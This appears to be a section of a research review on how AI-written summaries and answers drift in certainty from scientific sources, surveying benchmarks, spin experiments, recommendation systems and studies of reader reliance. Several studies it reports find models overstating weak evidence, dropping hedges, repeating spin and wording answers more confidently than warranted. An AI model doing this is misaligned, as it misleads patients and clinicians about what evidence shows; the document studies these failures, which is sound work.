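A summary that repeats an overstated abstract word for word has a certainty difference of zero. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, address this by comparing claims with the evidence in the body of the same paper. They built their reference scores from 872 machine-learning papers in four steps:

1. Eight language models vote on which sentences in the abstract and introduction state the researchers' own claims. This produced 10,641 claims.
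2. The models select sentences, tables and figures from the rest of the paper that support each claim.
3. They score the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated), first using the paper alone and then with each of its peer reviews.
4. For the test papers, the average of these scores becomes the reference.

For the evening-walk study, the evidence would be the results for the 240 participants and the description of how they reported their sleep. The claim "Walking makes older adults sleep longer" should score close to 1, and a version that says "may be linked" should score much lower.

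James and colleagues then trained smaller models to predict the scores. Training raised the best model's agreement with the reference from 0.32 to 0.58, on a scale where 1 means identical scores. In a demonstration on a paper about how models represent sentences, they kept the evidence fixed and varied the wording of a claim. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof, while one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1.

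They also used the aspects of certainty defined by Pei and Jurgens to see which kinds increased with overstatement. More overstated claims had more certain wording about probability and extent, such as "guaranteed" and "completely", but slightly fewer words such as "show" and "demonstrate". A check that looked only for strong reporting verbs would therefore miss many of the most overstated claims.

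The main weakness is that language models assigned the reference scores. Two people with doctoral-level knowledge scored 30 of the more than 10,000 claims, and agreement between their scores and the automatic ones had an alpha of 0.62. That is encouraging, but the sample is small.

The scores are meant to measure exaggerated wording, but the instructions also list too few experiments and missing details as reasons for a high score. A modest claim with thin support could therefore score as badly as a bold claim with better support. All the papers come from one field, and researchers wrote the claims, so the results don't show how well the method would work on AI summaries of medical studies.

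### Counting rhetoric and hesitation

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, proposes a measure that needs no source at all. The idea is that forceful language should be in proportion to the evidence a writer offers, so a mismatch should be visible in the text itself. A language model counts three things and divides each by the number of sentences:

- *Rhetorical devices*, such as lists of three parallel phrases and rhetorical questions.
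- *Genuine markers*, which tie a claim to evidence or a level of confidence, such as "may", "probably" and "we measured".
- *Performed hesitancy*, which sounds humble without specifying any doubt, such as "deeply nuanced" or "from a certain perspective".

The main score combines them:

divergence = (devices × performed hesitancy) ÷ (genuine markers + 1)

Bakhshi applied this to 225 argumentative texts, a third written by human experts, a third by non-experts and a third by four AI models. The average divergence was 0.009 for experts, 0.012 for non-experts and 0.017 for the models. Performed hesitancy was about twice as frequent in the models' texts as in those of either human group, and the models used nearly twice as many lists of three as the experts. The four models did not differ significantly from one another.

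The formula has a serious flaw as a measure of overstatement. Suppose a ten-sentence answer about evening walks contains four rhetorical devices, two phrases of performed hesitancy and three uses of "may". Its divergence is 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 1.3, or about 0.06. Changing every "may" to "is" raises the score only to 0.08. Deleting the two phrases of performed hesitancy instead reduces it to zero, however strongly the answer recommends walking. Confident prose without padding therefore scores low, although strengthened claims are often written that way. The genuine markers also include "certainly" and "clearly", so adding those words can lower the score.

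Nobody systematically checked the model's annotations against those of human coders. The prompts for the AI texts also asked for honest engagement with uncertainty, while the human writers had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks this made the models look better, but it could also have encouraged the vague phrases. The results are evidence that the models had a recognisable style in these essays, but they can't show drift because there was no source to compare the essays with.

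### What low agreement means for a certainty score

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) found the same disagreement as Belem and colleagues. Its annotators had degrees in relevant subjects and rated the certainty of findings from papers, news stories and tweets. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.44, and kappa was 0.20. Agreement on whether a sentence described a correlation or a cause was just as low, with a kappa of 0.21, so the causal ladder doesn't avoid the problem.

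Pei and Jurgens got much higher agreement, with an alpha of 0.67. They trained their annotators for an hour, kept those whose ratings matched the researchers' own, and then held practice rounds and discussions. This makes the ratings more consistent, but perhaps less like the impressions of untrained readers. Their sample also included many hedged sentences, which makes differences in certainty easier to see.

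Agreement seems to depend heavily on the size of the change. Three members of the team led by Belem labelled 150 of the pairs with known directions. Their kappa was about 0.74 for pairs in which a model had been used to raise or lower the certainty, but 0.22 for pairs meant to be equal. People can recognise a clear change and still disagree about whether a small one exists. The judge has the same difficulty. Belem and colleagues used a stronger model to settle the pairs on which the judge had given contradictory answers. The stronger model called half of them ties and gave contradictory answers on another third.

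If the disagreement is mostly random error, averaging can fix much of it. In the validation study, each pair received about 11 ratings. A standard formula for the reliability of an average, which treats the alpha of 0.25 as the reliability of one rating, gives:

(11 × 0.25) ÷ (1 + 10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79

On that assumption, the group's average rating is fairly stable even though individual ratings vary. But some readers may really take "suggests" as close to proof while others take it as a guess. A rewrite could then sound stronger to half of its readers and weaker to the rest, and the average would not show it.

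Random error can also make distortion look more common than it is. Wührl and colleagues report that certainty changed in 60% of their pairs, but annotators rated each text separately on a four-point scale, and their agreement was so low that two ratings of the same sentence would often differ. Most changes were between neighbouring points. When the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, only 15% of certain findings became uncertain and 13% of uncertain ones became certain.

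The measured rate depends heavily on the method, even for the same collection of news stories. Certainty rose in 33% of news pairs according to the human labels, but it changed in either direction in only 23.9% according to the judge's verdicts. The two samples were not identical, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as the true rate.

Comparisons between models on the same texts with the same judge are safer, because much of the error affects all the models alike. Clear changes are also more reliable than slight ones. For a single summary, a score of 1 is weak evidence that readers will find it more certain than its source. Someone checking a summary of an X-ray report would learn more from a list of the hedges the model removed, which a radiologist could compare with the original.

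## Fidelity to the source is too weak a standard

Suppose the abstract of the evening-walk study had ended with "Walking after dinner improves sleep". A summary that repeated this sentence would be faithful, and it would pass nearly every check described so far, because nearly all of them use the source as the standard. Readers would still be led to believe something the study doesn't support.

The same can happen when every source is modest in its claims. A system might describe one small trial accurately but miss larger trials with contradictory results, or report a weak study's result without mentioning why the study is weak. Some researchers therefore compare answers with what a careful reviewer would conclude from all the relevant evidence. They mostly take those conclusions from Cochrane, an international organisation whose volunteers write systematic reviews of treatments and rate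 the certainty of the evidence using GRADE.

### Sources that overstate their own results

AI systems can often read only a paper's abstract, because the full text is behind a paywall. Thelwall found that abstracts outside the social sciences and humanities tend to state the main result more strongly than discussions do. For that study, GPT-OSS 120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, read full papers from eight journals and rated the strength of their claims from 1 to 10.

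About 14,000 papers had an abstract, a discussion and a conclusion. The pattern held in six of the eight journals, including those on healthcare, agronomy and electronics, though the strongest claims were sometimes in the conclusion. A model that reads only abstracts could therefore faithfully repeat a claim that the researchers qualify a few pages later.

All the papers came from one publisher, and one model produced all the ratings. Thelwall deliberately didn't compare the ratings with people's, arguing that how a model reads the text is what matters. The model also received the whole paper each time, so the results don't show how it would have rated an abstract alone.

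Some abstracts go further and use *spin*, reporting that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite earlier research that found spin in about 60% of abstracts for randomised trials whose main result was not statistically significant. They tested 22 language models on 30 such abstracts from cancer trials. Researchers in an earlier study had paired each abstract with a rewritten version of similar length without spin, and had replaced the treatments' names with neutral labels.

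One trial compared two treatments for advanced breast cancer and found no significant difference in the time until the disease progressed (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% CI 0.74 to 1.14, where 1 means no difference). The original abstract still concluded that treatment A "was at least as effective as comparator B" and that it gave patients an additional option. The rewritten abstract concluded that treatment A "was not more effective".

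The models rated how likely each treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. Their ratings were on average 3.38 points higher after reading the version with spin than the version without it, compared with 0.71 points higher for human experts in the earlier study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as having spin or not, but spin still influenced its ratings more than it had influenced the experts'.

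The models' plain-language summaries retained spin from the abstracts. Three models given only these summaries rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the source abstract contained spin.

Yun and colleagues also tried three ways of reducing the effect.

| What the model received | Extra benefit attributed to treatments in abstracts with spin |
| --- | --- |
| The abstract and the question | 3.38 points |
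| Its own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 points |
| The correct verdict | 1.94 points |
| An instruction to look for spin first, then answer | 1.14 points |

On a larger set of 150 abstracts from other branches of medicine, the model's own verdict made no difference, and looking for spin first helped less than it had with the cancer trials.

The paired abstracts differ in more than tone. The rewritten breast cancer abstract adds death rates and leaves out a secondary result that looked slightly favourable, so some difference in the ratings may be reasonable. But the experts' ratings changed much less for the same pairs, so these differences in content can't explain the whole effect. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and newer ones may be less affected.

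### MedEvidence: the same studies as the reviewers

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the studies that Cochrane reviewers had used and checked whether the models reached the same conclusions. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 reviews. A question about evening walks would be "Is sleep duration higher, lower, or the same when comparing walking after dinner to no walk?" The model explains its reasoning, then chooses one of five answers.

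| Correct answer | What the reviewers had concluded |
| --- | --- |
| Higher | The treatment increases the outcome, or may increase it. |
| Lower | The treatment reduces the outcome, or may reduce it. |
| No difference | There was no difference, or no significant one. |
| Uncertain effect | The evidence was too uncertain to judge the effect. |
| Insufficient data | No study had enough data for an analysis. |

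Annotators took the conclusions from the reviews' abstracts and collected the studies behind each one. They kept a question only if the studies that reported usable figures together carried at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis. The models therefore didn't have to search for anything, and the studies they were given contained most of the numbers they needed.

Polzak and colleagues tested 24 models. DeepSeek V3 was the most accurate, at 62.4% (95% CI 56.4% to 68.5%), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Larger models did better only up to about 70 billion parameters, and extra training on medical text didn't help. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly.

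Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. Even the better models seldom chose it and often confused it with "no difference". The two answers mean very different things to a patient, because "no difference" is a finding, while "uncertain effect" means the evidence was not enough to reach one.

One question was whether daily testing of pupils and staff who had been in contact with a COVID-19 case led to more infections than ten days of isolation. The only study was a trial in schools. Cochrane's reviewers considered the result inconclusive because infection tests were missing for about a fifth of the staff and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference" without mentioning either problem. It also relied on the figure for symptomatic infections, although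 the question was about all infections. All the other models got the question wrong too.

Accuracy also depended on how many of the individual studies supported the reviewers' answer. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when all of them did and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack the scepticism that experts apply to weak studies.

That fall is hard to interpret, because DeepSeek V3 also produced the measure of agreement. It answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the reviewers'. If a question has only one study, this is almost the same task as the test, so a question that DeepSeek V3 often gets wrong will also tend to have low agreement. Accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence, which is better support for the conclusion because the reviewers, not DeepSeek V3, rated that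 certainty.

Polzak and colleagues then prompted the models to work more like experts, noting each study's design and population and grading its evidence on a standard scale before answering. Accuracy was still linked to the certainty of the evidence. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%.

The models may have had less information than the reviewers. Full text was available for only 114 of the 329 studies, and abstracts rarely include the details that make a reviewer distrust a trial, such as how many participants dropped out. The answer categories also don't measure the kind of drift this report began with. A model could drop every hedge without losing marks, because "may reduce" and "reduces" both count as "lower".

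### Newer systems

*MedEvidence* covers models from early 2025. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (Wang and Chen, 2025) included GPT-5 and still found accuracy of only 60% to 70% on questions from Cochrane reviews and narrative guidelines. Each doubling of a review's citation count raised the odds of a correct answer by about 30%, which suggests that models partly recall well-known conclusions instead of working them out.

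To prevent that, *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used 268 Cochrane reviews published after the models' training data ended. The models searched the web and wrote a paragraph answering each review's question. In the "clean-room" version of the test, a filter removed Cochrane's pages and anything published after the review.

A program splits the paragraph into single facts and a language model compares each with the review. The score for correctness is:

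factual precision = share of facts supported × (1 − share of facts contradicted)

If an answer about evening walks contained five facts, and the review supported three of them and contradicted one, its precision would be 0.6 (the share supported) × 0.8 (the share not contradicted), or 0.48. *Factual recall* is the share of the reviewers' conclusions that the answer covers, and F1 combines precision and recall.

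In the clean-room test, o3-deep-research had the highest average F1 of the original eight systems, at 0.34. GPT-6.1 Sol later reached 0.41. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95 when Jung and colleagues submitted them as answers. Of 20 sampled logs, 18 contained mistakes in drawing conclusions, such as overstating "very uncertain" evidence, while only 6 contained problems with finding or choosing sources.

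Consumer products made similar mistakes even though they had access to the reviews. At least one fact contradicted the review in 56% of answers from Google's AI Overviews and 51% of those from OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians. The scoring is harsh in that it counts a true fact as unsupported if the review doesn't mention it.

Of these tests, Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, looks most directly at wording. It has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four models that can run on a laptop searched the medical literature and answered each question three times, and a language model marked the answers against a list of criteria. One criterion requires wording that fits the certainty of the evidence:

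- **High:** a plain statement, such as "walking lengthens sleep".
- **Moderate:** "probably" or "likely".
- **Low:** "may" or "might".
- **Very low:** a statement that the effect is very uncertain.

The models lost this mark more often than any other, in 19% to 33% of answers, and in 48% when the evidence was low-certainty. In nearly all these cases, the answer named roughly the right level of certainty but described the effect in words that didn't fit it. The wording was too strong in about four-fifths of the mismatches. Even when a model had read the Cochrane review itself, its wording was too strong in 18% of answers.

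Checking fidelity to the source would catch that last group, since the models had dropped a hedge that was in their source, but it would miss a model's failure to find or read the current review. Of 20 low-scoring answers that Claude Opus 5.5 examined for Gumus, 17 relied on other sources for this reason. In one case, a model read a 2020 Cochrane review and accurately reported that the evidence was of low certainty. According to the review's record, newer reviews had replaced it, but the model didn't look for them. The current review has high-certainty evidence of no difference.

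Doctors have not yet checked the criteria or the marking. Almost half of the overstated answers also said plainly that a treatment makes little or no difference, and Gumus leaves doctors to decide whether an answer should lose a mark for this. By GRADE's logic it should, because weak evidence can neither establish a benefit nor rule one out.

### How models weigh a single result

The tests above score final answers. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) instead gave models a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell, and revealed up to 16 related results one at a time. After each result, the model stated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

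The size of each change is the *weight of evidence*:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds)

A move from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 4, a weight of about 6. Igoe and colleagues then checked how much such changes should have altered the odds, given how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. They summarise the comparison as a slope, which is 1 if the changes are the right size on average. With a slope of 0.5, the justified weight would have been 3, so the model should have moved only to 67%.

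All the models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had slopes below 1, so they overreacted to individual results. Even so, their probabilities were generally too low, given that half of the hypotheses were true. Their forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% every time. This complicates the claim that models lack scepticism, because these models were sceptical enough at first but then gave too much weight to each new result.

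Training can improve this. After Igoe and colleagues trained a small model with a reward for accurate probabilities, its slope rose from 0.13 to 0.89. But the evidence in their test was a list of short, standardised results, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary papers, where a model also has to notice a missing control group or a persuasive abstract.

Models may also give too much weight to who makes a claim. In *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026), four models gave their views on 12 health claims, then read a counterclaim. Its source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. When the evidence was weak, the models changed their views more if the source was more authoritative. A reviewer might trust the World Health Organization to describe a pilot study correctly, but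 would still treat the study as weak evidence.

### Trials of bowling balls and mustard gas

Most of the time, a faithful answer and a careful one are at least similar. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, constructed cases where they are completely different. They took 203 questions from MedEvidence and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with one of four substitutes:

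- A made-up word, such as "blirbex".
- A real treatment for something else, such as penicillin.
- An everyday object, such as a bowling ball.
- A poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin.

The rest of each report stayed the same, so a model might read that patients given a bowling ball did better than those given a placebo.

Nine models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly took the trials at face value. They could choose "uncertain" but rarely did when given the trial reports, and they answered much the same way for poisons as for made-up words. A prompt that encouraged scepticism helped a little, but even then every model's rate of choosing "uncertain" was, on average, at most 13 percentage points higher than it had been for the real treatments. For the poisons, up to 80% of responses showed no sign in their reasoning that anything was wrong.

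The models' answers expressed more doubt without the trial reports, so the models had some of the relevant knowledge and the reports overrode it. Mo and colleagues traced this inside one small model by training a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether a word stood for an everyday object or a medical treatment. After "toaster" had appeared about six times in the trial reports, the classifier consistently labelled it a treatment.

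Accepting "blirbex" is reasonable, because new drugs often have names like that. The problem is that the models treated mustard gas the same way. A literal answer is correct, since the question began "Given these studies", but someone who asks a medical question would want to know that the studies can't be right. In Qi and Lerman's tests, models hardly changed their answers on clearly false health claims, perhaps because they were asked whether they agreed with a claim, not what some studies had found.

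Mo and colleagues think models put too much emphasis on fidelity to their sources, though they accept that fidelity is usually desirable. They don't propose a rule for when a model should stop relying on its sources.

### Whether a reviewer's standard asks too much

One practical objection to this standard is that it needs an expert's answer to every question, and these take time to produce. Each MedEvidence question took about 20 minutes to prepare. The doctors who helped Jung and colleagues spent about six minutes on each fact, and two of them agreed only 69% of the time on whether a review supported or contradicted a fact (kappa 0.52). Answers also go out of date. Gumus could compare the review's conclusion with an earlier version for 29 EvidenceAgentBench questions, and the conclusion had changed for 11. Most documents that people ask a model to summarise have no expert review.

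An answer key can also penalise a sensible answer. When Gumus hid the Cochrane reviews, 10 of 17 low-scoring answers scored low because they expressed less certainty than the reviewers had. The models had accurately described the evidence they could find, which was thinner than the reviewers'.

A second objection is that the standard mixes reporting what a study found with judging how strong its evidence is. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper wants to know what is in it. If the model tones down the conclusion because it rates the study as weak, the reader can't separate the researchers' conclusion from the model's assessment. A low score may also mean either that the model misread a study or that it read the study correctly and gave it too much weight. DeepSeek V3 did both in the question about COVID-19 testing.

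The practical objection is weaker than it seems, because some tests don't require knowing the right answer. Yun and colleagues compared a model's ratings of the same trial with and without spin, so they didn't have to decide how beneficial each treatment was. A reader who relies on the results should give both versions similar ratings. Someone still has to write the second version, but that is easier than reviewing all the evidence on a treatment.

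A model can often report a conclusion and the reason to doubt it without adding its own judgement. The breast cancer abstract gave the hazard ratio and its confidence interval, so a summary could state that the researchers called treatment A at least as effective as the alternative, and that it did not delay the disease significantly longer. Both statements are faithful, and a reader who sees them together is much less likely to be misled. When someone asks a question instead of requesting a summary, the system has to make some judgements anyway, because it must decide which studies to use.

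Checking a summary only against its source can't catch a flaw that isn't visible in the source. A model summarising an old trial may have information about three larger trials that have since contradicted it. Mentioning them would help most readers, but the check would count the warning as unsupported content.

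## Generalising and advising are part of a useful answer

A strict check against the source would penalise other helpful content besides a warning about newer trials. Suppose someone asks whether their mother should walk after dinner. The system describes the participants in the evening-walk study, the extra sleep they reported and the confidence interval, then stops. Every statement is faithful to the source, but the person still has to work out whether their mother resembles the participants, whether walking caused the extra sleep, and whether the gain is worth the risk of a fall. These are the hardest steps, and the person may never have read a study before.

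People who defend generalising and advising think an answer should not stop at what a study found about its participants. Researchers who study 240 people usually want to learn about people outside the study, and a doctor can use a trial's results to treat a new patient only by generalising beyond the trial's participants. If an answer leaves out the generalisation, readers make it themselves, and nobody can check it.

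Grawitch extends this argument to summaries. He thinks people read them as "sense-making tools, not as compressed replicas of primary texts", so some stretching of the original wording is "arguably part of the job". He also points out that Peters and Chin-Yee stretch their own findings, since they counted changes of wording in summaries and then discussed what those changes mean for developers and the public. He thinks this shows how hard it is to discuss bias and risk without generalising, and he doesn't call it a flaw.

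Peters and Chin-Yee accept part of the argument, but not where the user "asks specifically only for a summary".

### Being asked for a summary and being asked for advice

That condition matters because someone who asks for a summary may want to judge the study for themselves, or to tell a colleague what the researchers concluded. If the summary of the evening-walk abstract ends with "older adults should walk after dinner", the reader will probably attribute the advice to the researchers, who never gave it. Someone who asks what their mother should do, however, expects the system to interpret the findings.

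Many requests call for both a summary and advice. A person might paste in an abstract and ask what it means for their mother. The system can still report the finding first and then give its advice, so that the reader can tell them apart. Grawitch's argument is weakest when a summary mixes the finding with the advice.

The usefulness argument shows that a good answer sometimes needs a generalisation or a recommendation, but not that either has to sound certain. "A short walk seems worth trying, though the evidence is thin" is only a few words longer than "Older adults should walk after dinner" and about as easy to act on.

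### Making a recommendation checkable

A recommendation is easier to check if the answer marks it as an inference, names the evidence behind it, and says how strong that evidence is and when the recommendation applies. Here is how an answer about the evening walk might do this.

| Part of the answer | What someone can check |
| --- | --- |
| In one study of 240 older adults, those who walked after dinner reported about 18 more minutes of sleep a night. | Whether the abstract reports this |
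| The study can't show that walking was the reason, but the suggestion below assumes that it helped. | Whether other research supports the assumption |
| A short walk seems worth trying, though the evidence is weak. | Whether "weak" is the right grade for one observational study |
| This is for someone who is steady on their feet and has a well-lit route. | Whether that describes the mother |

An ordinary support check would still reject the last two rows because the abstract contains neither. A checker would need different rules for them, and only the family can verify the last one.

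Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, describe a system called SCEPTER that automates much of this for clinicians. It works in six steps:

1. A language model turns a written case into a list of symptoms, medicines and circumstances, then proposes three hypotheses about it.
2. The system searches PubMed for each hypothesis, discards papers that don't fit the case, and extracts individual claims from the remaining abstracts.
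3. It scores each claim for relevance and for quality of method. It multiplies the quality score by a weight for the type of study, from 1.0 for a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of several studies) and 0.9 for a randomised trial to 0.7 for a cohort study and 0.25 for expert opinion.
4. It flags claims on the same topic that point in opposite directions.
5. It compares the claims on relevance, quality and the amount of research behind the hypothesis. A claim drops out if another is at least as good on all three and better on one.
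6. A language model writes up to five recommendations, each of which must rest on at least one surviving claim.

The weights stop a confident opinion from outranking a careful study. If the model gave an opinion and a cohort study the same quality score of 0.8, their weighted scores would be 0.2 and 0.56. The system also discards any recommendation that it can't trace to a claim and a paper.

Each recommendation is then graded "Strong" if at least two randomised trials or meta-analyses support it, "Moderate" if the supporting evidence is mostly observational, and "Weak" if that evidence is mostly case reports or expert opinion.

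One test case was a student with anxiety and insomnia who drank five cups of coffee a day. A clinician asked whether the research supported cutting down. The system answered that several studies linked heavy coffee drinking to anxiety and poor sleep, but that the evidence was low-level because they were all observational and couldn't establish a cause. This answer is useful and leaves out nothing important. Yet under the grading rule, a recommendation based on the same studies would be graded "Moderate".

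SCEPTER's grades are cruder than those of GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, and they can themselves exaggerate the evidence. In SCEPTER, the type of study determines the grade, so two small trials of a treatment with serious side effects could produce a "Strong" recommendation. The evening-walk study would be graded "Moderate", although a GRADE panel would probably rate its evidence low or very low.

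Bâra and Oprea tried the system on 150 cases from a university counselling service. On average, it reduced 576 papers to three recommendations. Five psychologists rated the output on eight questions. Their average scores were between 4.5 and 5 out of 5, including 4.8 for how far they would trust the recommendations. Bâra and Oprea had no independent set of correct recommendations to compare the output with, so the scores show that the psychologists liked the system but not that its advice was right.

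### Knowing a guideline and applying it to a patient

A recommendation can cite excellent evidence that doesn't apply to the person asking. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this. The benchmark has 319 multiple-choice questions about guidelines, 852 short cases that state the clinical question, and 365 real laboratory reports that don't identify the problem.

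Doctors broke each expected response to a case or report into separate criteria and linked every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Because a cited guideline might not apply to the case, they also compared the case with the conditions in the document, including the patient's age, symptoms, other illnesses and medicines, the laboratory method and units, and the country. An AI auditor labelled each criterion as verified, lacking evidence or not applicable to the case, and the doctors reviewed its findings. The doctors also matched the wording of the criteria to the certainty of the evidence, so they did not treat "suggestive of" and "diagnostic of" as interchangeable.

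A model's score is the share of available points it earned, with no points for any item on which it made a safety-critical error. Ten models scored from 0.975 to 0.997 on the guideline questions, 0.292 to 0.658 on the short cases, and 0.182 to 0.447 on the laboratory reports. For the reports, Zhao and colleagues also scored each stage of the reasoning.

| Stage | What the response had to do | Average score |
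| --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying information | Pick out the results that matter | 0.770 |
| Calculation | Work out any score or corrected value the case needs | 0.392 |
| Matching evidence | State the relevant rule and name a source for it | 0.165 |
| Applying evidence | Use the rule to reach a judgement about this patient | 0.366 |
| Recommendation | Propose suitable next steps | 0.160 |
| Avoiding critical errors | Avoid mistakes such as altering a result or misusing a threshold | 0.955 |

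Some of these scores probably understate what the models could do. The models were prompted to interpret the case, not to cite sources, so a correct response could still lose points for not citing the expected source, usually a Chinese guideline or consensus statement. The score for recommendations may be low for a similar reason, if some models treated next steps as outside an "interpretation". Longer responses also scored higher.

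Responses could earn points for applying evidence without naming a source, so a low score here is harder to attribute to a missing citation. Models' scores at this stage ranged from 0.207 to 0.702. But doctors agreed with one another least at this stage (kappa 0.48 to 0.69), which makes the marking less reliable than at other stages.

These results weaken the case for letting a model take the hardest step without showing how. They don't show that users would do better alone, since neither doctors nor laypeople took the test. If both the model and the user are likely to make mistakes in applying evidence, writing down the assumptions helps, because the user can correct the ones about their own circumstances.

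### Whether readers discount a broad claim

Another defence of strong wording is that leaving a study's details out of a summary does little harm if everyone understands "Walking improves sleep" to mean that one study suggested it does.

Peters and colleagues tested how people read such sentences in their experiment on generics. They took 18 findings from psychology and medicine and wrote each in three forms: as a generic ("Statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). They collected ratings from 192 laypeople, from 240 people with postgraduate degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, and from 50 runs each of ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The ratings covered how widely each finding applied, from only the people studied (1) to all people (5), and how credible it was.

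Across all groups, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower for breadth than the generics, and the hedged versions 0.30 lower. Wording therefore had a small effect on how broadly people thought a result applied. The past tense also made findings slightly more credible, by 0.05 points, which suggests that precise reporting need not sound unconvincing. Hedges made them 0.14 points less credible.

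Psychologists rated the generics about 0.3 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points narrower. People with advanced degrees in other subjects didn't differ significantly from laypeople. So the readers who discounted broad claims most were those trained in the relevant fields, who least need a simplified summary. ChatGPT-5 rated the generics 0.25 points broader than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points broader.

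The experiment also casts doubt on whether writing summaries in the past tense would stop many readers from generalising. Rewording a finding from a generic statement to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how broadly it applied by about half a point more than laypeople's. Laypeople still took the past-tense version to apply quite widely.

Readers who gave a sentence a high rating for breadth may have recognised how much it claimed without believing it. Also, 179 of the 192 laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so the results may not hold for people with less education.

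Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Of the people who chose one, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% preferred "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second in 52% of its runs. It argued partly from usefulness, saying this wording is "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use", but most of the people it would be writing for seem to prefer the first.

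Participants also preferred a hedge that people can act on. Many found "might" too vague to be informative, but thought "the study suggests" struck a good balance.

### When the wording is cautious but the advice is not

Replacing causal words with weaker ones may not protect readers if the advice stays the same. Alvarez-Vargas, Braithwaite and colleagues (2023), in *Hedges, mottes, and baileys*, gave 142 people, mostly psychology researchers, abstracts of two invented observational studies. One was about children's scientific reasoning and later college attendance, and the other was about early reading and later test scores. Each participant saw one abstract with words such as "causes" and one with words such as "predicts". Both versions of an abstract ended with the same policy recommendation, which made sense only if the relationship was causal.

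Participants rated the quality of the study 0.34 to 0.53 points higher on a five-point scale when the abstract used "predicts", depending on which participants the analysis included. They also thought the study supported the recommendation slightly better, by 0.20 points in the full sample. The estimates for smaller groups were similar but not statistically significant. In the raw averages, the whole difference came from the abstract on scientific reasoning (2.31 against 1.94), while the two versions of the reading abstract scored almost the same (2.18 and 2.20). Cautious wording is meant to reduce support for a policy, but there is no sign that it did so here, and only weak evidence that it increased support.

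This partly supports the defenders. Trained readers marked a study down when it made a causal claim its design couldn't justify. They were less alert when the recommendation only implied the same claim. Many may not have seen "predicts" as cautious, since 53 participants said both of their abstracts used explicitly causal language.

If an AI answer changed "makes older adults sleep longer" to "is linked to longer sleep" but kept "so they should walk after dinner", the visible overstatement would be gone, but the advice would still assume that walking lengthens sleep. An answer that states this assumption openly, like the one in the table above, lets the reader question it. Alvarez-Vargas and colleagues deliberately left out laypeople, partly because earlier research suggests that the strength of a study's design has little influence on whether laypeople infer a cause.

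### Confident wording and reliance

Readers can discount strong wording only if they recognise when it is undeserved. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people are bad at this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In two experiments, 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was correct.

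The researchers used a statistic called AUC to measure how well people separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities, but only about 0.59 to 0.60 for people who read the models' ordinary explanations.

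In the second experiment, the answers varied in length and began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or similar words. Firmer wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answer, but the extra length didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This is a problem for detailed advice, because a thorough explanation can make a weak recommendation more convincing without making it easier to judge.

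Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. But people's own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The models are old, and confidence in a trivia answer is not the same as strength of evidence. Still, readers evidently used the wording to judge how far to trust an answer.

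*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) describes a similar risk outside English. Bilingual participants saw answers to difficult questions and chose whether to rely on each one or look it up. The estimated risk of relying too much on the answers was high in every language tested, and nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English.

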